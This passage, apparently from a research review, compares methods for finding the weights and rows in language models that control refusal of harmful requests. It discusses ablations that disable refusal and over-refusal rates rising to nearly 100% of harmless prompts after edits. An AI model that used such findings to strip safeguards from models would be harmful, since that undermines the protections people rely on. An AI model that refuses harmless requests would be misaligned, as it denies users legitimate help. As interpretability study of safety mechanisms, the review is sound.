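Eswar and colleagues found a similar pattern using layer-wise relevance propagation. For each kind of harm, they took the 1% of rows with the largest contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the IoU was 0.445 between hate and crime and 0.287 between medical and legal harm, but at most 0.13 between topics from different pairs. Two random sets of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.005. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same two groups less strongly. A second sample of prompts on each topic would show how much of the difference is due to topic and how much to sampling.

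### Rows, LoRA matrices and layers

The other methods in Li and colleagues' comparison were no more consistent. SafeNeuron's ten-way IoU ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across models, and fell to 0.14–0.19 without utility rows and columns.

NLSR trains small LoRA matrices to make the model safer, then picks the largest 20% of their entries as safety weights. The IoU was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Mistral-7B. With utility entries removed, it was below 0.1 for all three. The overlap for Mistral was small even allowing for the strictness of IoU, since an IoU of 0.01 means that at most 9% of each set was common to all ten. This may be because LoRA multiplies two matrices together, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in nearly the same way while producing very different entries.

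SafeLayer looks for a run of neighbouring layers where the model starts to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. All ten datasets gave similar evidence that such layers exist. SafeLayer then finds their exact boundaries by scaling the layers' weights and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts, although they had to write their own refusal judge because the original code was unavailable. The boundary also depended on which harmless requests they used. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusals peaked when the scaled region ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the set of requests.

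### A stable ranking can be wrong

Wanda's sets overlap more than SNIP's, but that doesn't make Wanda the better score. Ranking weights by size alone uses no data, so it gives the same list every time, whether or not those weights are related to refusal. In Qi and colleagues' noise tests, SNIP's top weights had slightly more effect on refusal than Wanda's on every model.

Eswar and colleagues directly compared stability with validity, but for ordinary language rather than refusal. They used Wikipedia text to score the rows of five base models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and ranked all of a model's rows together. They then zeroed rows from each end of the ranking in separate tests and measured the damage by perplexity. If the score is valid, removing the lowest-scoring rows should do little damage and removing the highest-scoring rows should do a lot.

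To measure stability, they computed each score on 8 text samples and again on 128 samples that included those 8. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any weights were removed. The two stability columns compare the rankings from 8 and 128 samples.

| Score | Rank correlation | IoU of lowest 30% of rows | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
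|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over each row | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activity | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Random | – | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Wanda's ranking was almost perfectly stable, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows destroyed the model. The resulting perplexity of 360,083 is worse than uniform guessing over Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Integrated gradients was less stable but much better at finding rows that could be removed with little damage. Even so, removing this many rows by its ranking cut average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.67 to 0.38, when a ruined model scores about 0.3. With only 10% of rows removed, perplexity was 18 for integrated gradients and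 already about 20,000 for Wanda.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each score by its validity gap, the perplexity after removing the rows it ranks most important minus the perplexity after removing those it ranks least important. A large gap can be misleading. Wanda's gap on Llama-3.1-8B is about 616,000, but removing rows from either end ruined the model, and differences between perplexities above roughly 100,000 are a poor guide to which rows matter. The damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is more informative. On Qwen3-8B, removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones, although its rank correlation was 0.9997.

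Wanda's formula explains its stability. The row version sums $|W_{ij}|$ times the typical size of input $j$ over all the inputs. The weights are fixed, every row of a matrix uses the same inputs, and a few samples are enough to estimate the size of those inputs. Because these quantities barely depend on the data, more data can't correct the ranking.

The instability of integrated gradients, however, did little harm. The rows it ranked lowest with 8 samples and with 128 had an IoU of 0.76, but the resulting perplexities were 123 and 98. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with C4, a collection of web pages, the IoU with the original selection was 0.77 and perplexity rose to 206. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the collapse that followed Wanda's nearly unchanged selection. Different sets of rows can be almost equally dispensable, and different sets of weights might likewise work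 almost equally well for disabling refusal. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a score has failed.

### What the language test shows about Wanda

Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to compare single weights within a row, but Eswar and colleagues add up the scores in each row and compare rows from every layer. A row can then rank low just because the inputs to its whole matrix are small. Wei and colleagues also use Wanda, but they avoid this problem by selecting the same share of weights from every row. The language test therefore shows that a stable score can be invalid, but not that Wanda is invalid for single weights.

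The choice of layers also matters a lot when rows are compared across layers. Wanda gives higher scores to rows in late layers, while integrated gradients and relevance propagation give higher scores to rows in early and middle layers. To check how much these layer differences explain, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows matched by layer, as in their refusal tests.

| Rows removed (30%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
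|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows in the same layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows in the same layers | 459 | 649 |
| Random rows from anywhere | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

Choosing the right layers accounts for most of the improvement over random removal. Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients also did much less damage than removing random rows from the same layers. With relevance propagation, random rows from the same layers were slightly safer to remove than the chosen ones. But relevance propagation clearly beat matched random rows when the task was to increase refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. That task used the other end of the ranking and a different target, so a score's success or failure in one use doesn't establish whether it is valid in another.

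### Weights that work across harm types

If weights found with one kind of harm also affect the model's behaviour on other kinds, that is better evidence of a common mechanism than overlap alone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, using one Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They looked for weights that produce harmful answers rather than refusals.

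They used a signed version of SNIP. For each weight, they averaged $W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$ over harmful requests and answers, and selected only weights whose removal should make those answers less likely. They then excluded the top utility weights, found using ordinary SNIP, which takes absolute values. The signed average is useful here because the answers came from an altered version of the model that no longer refused, so the cancellation that affects a model's own responses doesn't apply.

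The selected sets made up around 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and measured harmful answers about another, such as hate speech. They excluded any calibration request that involved both. Removing the weights for one topic substantially reduced harmful answers on almost all the others, even when the researchers had disabled refusal and started the answer for the model. The sets for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

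Controls support the choice of weights. Removing equal numbers of random weights of similar size from the same matrices left harmful answers at their original level. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top-ranked ones. But the edited models also followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. With refusal disabled, they often wrote incoherent text in reply to harmful requests.

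These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. The weights behind harmful answers were largely separate from those behind refusal, and sets that overlap only partly can still have similar effects. The scores also differ, and ordinary SNIP also picks up weights that affect only how a refusal is phrased. If those phrasing weights change from one dataset to the next, the overlap will be low even if the weights that support refusal stay the same. A signed score aimed at the choice between refusing and complying might be more consistent across datasets.

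The size of the datasets may also matter. Orgad and colleagues found that 412 examples worked better than 128 for identifying utility weights, and that using more brought no meaningful improvement. Li and colleagues used 128, so part of the disagreement they measured could be sampling noise. They also did not ablate any of the sets of weights they compared. One could test whether refusal depends on the weights common to all ten sets by comparing the effect of removing only those weights with the effect of removing an equal number of top-scoring weights found with just one dataset.

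## Do different scores pick the same weights?

Two scores can pick different weights even when they use the same calibration data. Eswar and colleagues measured this for refusal by comparing the top 1% of rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation and by integrated gradients, using the same prompts, refusal margin and penalty for rows that matter for language. Across four models and five types of harm, the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets was between 0.030 and 0.059. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of 0.005. Yet zeroing the rows chosen by either method increased refusal.

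The paper describes these figures as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, which is too low because IoU divides by the union. If two sets of equal size have an IoU of $J$, each shares $2J/(1+J)$ of its rows with the other, so the true range is 6% to 11%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% contains about 13,800 rows. For hate, the two methods shared about 1,530 of them, compared with 138 expected by chance.

The methods mostly disagree about individual rows, though they also tend to pick rows from different layers. In that model, 44% of relevance propagation's top rows for hate were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of integrated gradients' were in the first third. Random sets with the same split between thirds would still share about 130 rows, so differences in depth this coarse hardly affect the overlap.

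The sets of rows that Eswar and colleagues compared differ somewhat from the sets they zeroed to increase refusal. Their edits zeroed 0.5% to 15% of rows, depending on the model, method and type of harm. For hate in Llama-3.2-3B, each method zeroed 5%. Larger sets overlap more, so the IoU of those edits was probably above 0.06, although most of the rows could still differ.

### How set size affects overlap

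The two methods' selections overlapped much more for ordinary language. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by their importance for predicting Wikipedia text and selected 30% of them. The selections from relevance propagation, integrated gradients and their consensus had an average IoU of 0.63 to 0.68. The consensus averages the other two rankings, so it is bound to overlap with both. The IoU between relevance propagation and integrated gradients alone was 0.49 to 0.55.

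Most of the gap between these figures and the ones for refusal comes from set size. Two random sets that each contain a share $q$ of the rows have an expected IoU of about

$$\frac{q}{2-q},$$

which is 0.005 for 1% of rows and 0.18 for 30%. Size matters even when the rankings are related, because moderately correlated rankings agree less about their extremes than about broad groups. The table shows this for Llama-3.2-1B, where the two language rankings had a rank correlation of 0.70. The third column gives the IoU that this correlation would produce if the scores, suitably rescaled, followed a joint normal distribution.

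| Rows selected | Random sets | Expected from a correlation of 0.70 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, for refusal | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.035–0.051 |
| 20%, for language | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.42 in attention, 0.54 in the MLP |
| 30%, for language | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.43 in attention, 0.54 in the MLP |
| 50%, for language | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 in attention, 0.60 in the MLP |

The language results are roughly what the correlation predicts. At 1%, the same correlation would give an IoU of only 0.16, so a low IoU for refusal is unsurprising. The measured IoU is even lower, and corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.4.

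The contrastive score may explain the remaining difference. It subtracts a row's rank on harmless prompts from its rank on harmful ones, and most rows rank similarly on both. The subtraction therefore removes most of the ranking information the two methods share but keeps the errors in both ranks.

### Rows that only one method picks

Eswar and colleagues also tested the rows on which the methods disagree. In the language test, these were rows that relevance propagation selected at 30% and integrated gradients didn't. Removing the ones that relevance propagation ranked low damaged Llama-3.1-8B less than removing the corresponding consensus rows (a perplexity of 28, compared with 66). Removing the ones it ranked high did more damage (3.3 million, compared with 1.5 million). Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that disagreement carries a stronger causal signal than agreement.

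This conclusion is doubtful because the sets probably differed in size. With an IoU of about 0.49, each method shares two thirds of its rows with the other, which leaves about 10% of the model's rows that only one method picks. Eswar and colleagues don't mention matching the sizes. Their own figures for the consensus at 10% are better than those for the disputed rows:

| Lowest-ranked rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
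|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Consensus, 30% of rows | 66 | 187 |
| Only relevance propagation's choices, probably about 10% | 28 | 63 |
| Consensus, 10% of rows | 16 | 29 |

Among the top-ranked rows, removing more doesn't reliably raise perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the consensus's top 5% of rows gave a perplexity of 3.3 million, about the same as removing the disputed rows and twice as high as removing the consensus's top 30%. A smaller set can therefore look better on this measure even if its rows weren't chosen better.

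Another result in the same test suggests that the sizes need checking. Removing the rows that both methods ranked in the lowest 30% raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity only from 10.6 to 10.7. That set should contain every row in the consensus's lowest 5%, yet removing only those rows raised perplexity to 12.6.

### The better method depends on the model

If one method were more accurate, it should do better on every model. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused after each method's best edit to that model, with relevance propagation first and integrated gradients second.

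| Type of harm | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 75, 92 | 80, 94 | 82, 84 | 96, 91 |
| Crime | 69, 88 | 81, 98 | 91, 84 | 97, 91 |
| Adult content | 41, 81 | 41, 77 | 49, 54 | 88, 95 |
| Medical | 59, 52 | 51, 72 | 74, 58 | 67, 66 |
| Legal | 20, 46 | 33, 62 | 48, 54 | 50, 55 |

Integrated gradients was clearly better on the two small models. It lost there only once, on medical prompts, and that loss counts for little because relevance propagation had to zero 15% of the rows and raised perplexity from 25 to 99. On the two larger models, each method did better in five comparisons. But each rate is based on 500 prompts, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be chance. Only four of these gaps exceed 6 points before rounding. Three favour relevance propagation (Llama-3.1-8B on crime and medical prompts, and Qwen3-8B on crime prompts),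 and one favours integrated gradients (Qwen3-8B on adult content).

Relevance propagation's higher refusal rates for hate and crime came with more over-refusal. The unedited Qwen3-8B already refused 60% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. After relevance propagation's edits for hate and crime, it refused 99% and 100% of them, compared with 94% and 87% after integrated gradients' edits.

In the language test, the order of the methods was roughly the opposite. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows did less damage to the two small Llama models when the rows were ranked by relevance propagation, and less damage to the three larger models, including Gemma-3-12B, when they were ranked by integrated gradients. This pattern is weaker than it looks, because perplexity on the small models was then between 288 and 993, which makes them of little use. With only 10% of rows removed, integrated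 gradients did better on Llama-3.2-3B as well. Still, a method's success on one task doesn't predict its success on the other.

Eswar and colleagues attribute the reversal in refusal to depth. They argue that the early-layer rows that integrated gradients selects in Llama-3.1-8B have strong effects because more layers follow them, but that these rows also affect harmless prompts. For adult content, every setting that produced useful refusal also made the model refuse at least 18% of harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B both methods favour early layers, and Eswar and colleagues say relevance propagation picks out the relevant rows there more sharply. They report depth only for hate in the two 8B models, so the explanation hasn't been tested on the small models, where integrated gradients has its largest lead.

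### SNIP, Wanda and ActSVD

The same comparison is missing for the scores that started this line of work. The main text of Wei and colleagues' paper compares SNIP, Wanda and ActSVD by what happens after removal, but doesn't report how much the weights they select for refusal overlap. Li and colleagues compare each of SNIP and Wanda with itself across datasets, and Qi and colleagues compare the effects of adding noise. Neither main text reports how many weights both SNIP and Wanda select.

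The similar results for SNIP and Wanda in the noise tests don't settle the matter, since largely different weights could have similar effects.

Measured overlap between the two scores would need a stricter baseline than chance, because both multiply by the weight's size. Suppose a row's weights and gradients are independent and normally distributed, and all its inputs are equally active. Wanda then ranks the weights by size alone, but the top 5% by SNIP and the top 5% by Wanda would still share about 34% of their weights. That is an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.026 for random sets. Only an IoU well above 0.21 would suggest that the scores have more in common than weight size.

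This comparison doesn't apply directly to ActSVD, because ActSVD selects directions rather than weights. One could instead compare how much each edit changes the layer's outputs, and along which directions.

### Coarse locations

Scores that pick different individual weights might still identify the same part of the model as important. Four studies make claims of this kind, but they measure different things.

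| Study | What it measures | Result | Size of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Overlap between safety and utility rankings | Lower in the MLP than in attention | Not relevant to overlap |
| Eswar and colleagues | Rows that promote compliance mainly on harmful prompts | 77.6% of relevance propagation's top 1% are in the gate and up projections of Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% of rows |
| Qi and colleagues | Sensitivity of a judge's safety rating to small changes in weights | Value projections and MLPs in middle layers; late MLP experts in mixture-of-experts models | Value projections have about 2% of block weights in Llama3-8B |
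| Zong and colleagues | Refusal gained by copying weights from a safety-trained model | 61 of 100 harmful prompts with MLP weights, 8 with attention weights | The MLP has about 87% of block weights |

Three of the four results favour the MLP, and the fourth includes it, but the agreement is weaker than that count suggests. As explained earlier, the low overlap that Wei and colleagues found doesn't show that the MLP matters for refusal, and the concentration that Eswar and colleagues found is modest.

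Allowing for size also changes the transplant result. The figures in the table come from a larger follow-up test on the first pair of models, using prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying the MLP weights produced 7.6 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights, but the MLP has about 7 times as many weights, so the two parts did about equally well per weight. This comparison is rough because refusals needn't grow in proportion to the number of weights copied. A better test would copy the same number of randomly chosen weights from each part. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention.

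Qi and colleagues and Zong and colleagues come closest to asking the same question, since both measure how changing weights affects the safety of a model's replies. They partly agree about depth, as both point to the middle of the network or slightly before it. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, layers 8 to 11 were the best group. They seem to disagree about attention, where Qi and colleagues found the value projections especially sensitive.

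Both findings could be true. A weight is sensitive if a small change to it would affect safety, whether or not safety training changed it. A transplant only detects weights that differ between the two models. If safety training left a sensitive value projection almost unchanged, copying it would do little, but adding noise to it could still disrupt refusal.

Even within the transplant study, the location of the weights behind refusal depends on the model. In the follow-up test, copying the second half of the network produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half. In the other pair of models, the first half did better on two of three benchmarks, by 18 to 0 and 10 to 0 out of 30, and the halves tied on the third.

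The shift to late layers in mixture-of-experts models is harder to assess. Qi and colleagues add up the scores of all the weights in a layer, and most of the weights in these models belong to the experts. Large totals for the experts are therefore unsurprising, but the experts' share of the weights doesn't explain why late experts score higher than middle ones.

### Why the scores disagree

Scores can pick different weights even when they have the same target. In the refusal test, relevance propagation and integrated gradients had the same target but chose mostly different rows. Different targets may well add to the disagreement between other scores. SNIP's target is the likelihood of a refusal text, Expected Safety Impact's is a judge's rating, and Wanda's is only the size of a layer's output.

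The same test rules out a difference in units as a general explanation, since both methods scored rows. Units could still matter when comparing SNIP, which scores individual weights, with a row-based method. If they do, adding up the SNIP scores in each row should make the two methods agree more. Counting the top-ranked weights in each row wouldn't work, because Wei and colleagues select the same share of weights from every row before subtracting the utility weights.

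**Redundancy** is Eswar and colleagues' own explanation. They conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace in which many different sets of rows are each enough. They relate this to work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent refusal directions in models' internal activity. But the experiment shows only that edits to different rows can have the same effect, which can happen without redundancy. Suppose two separate groups of rows each push a model toward compliance with a strength of 3, and the rest of the model pushes toward refusal with a strength of 4. The model complies, because 6 is more than 4. Zeroing either group leaves 3 against 4, so the model refuses. Both edits work and they share no rows, but neither group is a backup for the other, because the model needs both to comply.

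If refusal itself had backups, removing one set of weights that supports it would change little, and removing two sets together would end it. None of these studies tested this with two separate sets. Wei and colleagues ended most refusals in Llama-2-7B-chat by removing a single safety-only set, which is evidence against complete backups in that model.

The transplants are also evidence against several complete copies of refusal in different layers. If such copies existed, transplanting one group of layers should have been enough. In the follow-up test, transplanting a single group of four MLP layers produced between 4 and 13 refusals, depending on the group, and transplanting all seven groups together produced 61. The separate results add up to between 48 and 60, which fits many partial contributions better than a few interchangeable ones. The contributions still interact, since leaving out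 the last group raised the total to 64.

If sampling noise explained why the methods pick different weights, each method would disagree with itself on new data about as much as it disagrees with other methods. In the language test, each method agreed with itself much more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest-scoring 30% of rows from 64 samples and from 128 samples had an IoU of 0.86 for relevance propagation and 0.91 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.49 to 0.50 between the two methods. The within-method figures are somewhat inflated because the larger sample included the smaller one, but noise is still unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement in that test. It could matter more for refusal, where the score subtracts two similar rankings based on only 64 pairs of prompts. Repeating each method on a second set of pairs would show how much noise affects the refusal scores.

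Averaging the two methods' rankings gives a partial check, because it should cancel errors that the methods don't share. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. Edits based on the averaged ranking produced more refusal than either method alone for crime (95%) and medical prompts (80%), but less than either for legal prompts (38%).

Errors that two scores share make them agree too well. In the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda and average activity each chose 30% of the rows, and the two sets had an IoU of 0.91. Both scores rank a row highly if its outputs tend to be large, and both failed the language test, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. Wanda's ranking was negatively correlated with those of relevance propagation (−0.43) and integrated gradients (−0.58), which did much better in that test. These figures apply to whole rows compared across layers, so they don't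 show how Wanda and SNIP would compare on single weights within a row.

The last possibility is that no well-defined region exists. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread across the model and depend on the input, that a safety region may have only a rough boundary, or that other weights may take over when researchers freeze the ones they identified. The matched controls rule out the extreme version, in which any rows in the right layers would work.

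If the boundary is rough, many rows should be nearly equal candidates, and small differences between methods should decide which ones reach the top 1%. The results for hate in Llama-3.1-8B fit this. Under relevance propagation, 5.8% of rows showed a strong contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 8.5% under integrated gradients. If both methods had drawn their top 1% at random from the same 8.5% of rows, they would have shared about 12% of their choices, close to the 11% they did share.

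A rough boundary around a single region can't explain why the two methods disagree on legal prompts in Qwen3-8B. Each method found a strong contrast in only about 2.5% of rows for these prompts. Random draws from a common pool of that size would share about 40% of their rows, but the two methods shared 6%, so they apparently drew from largely different pools for this type of harm.
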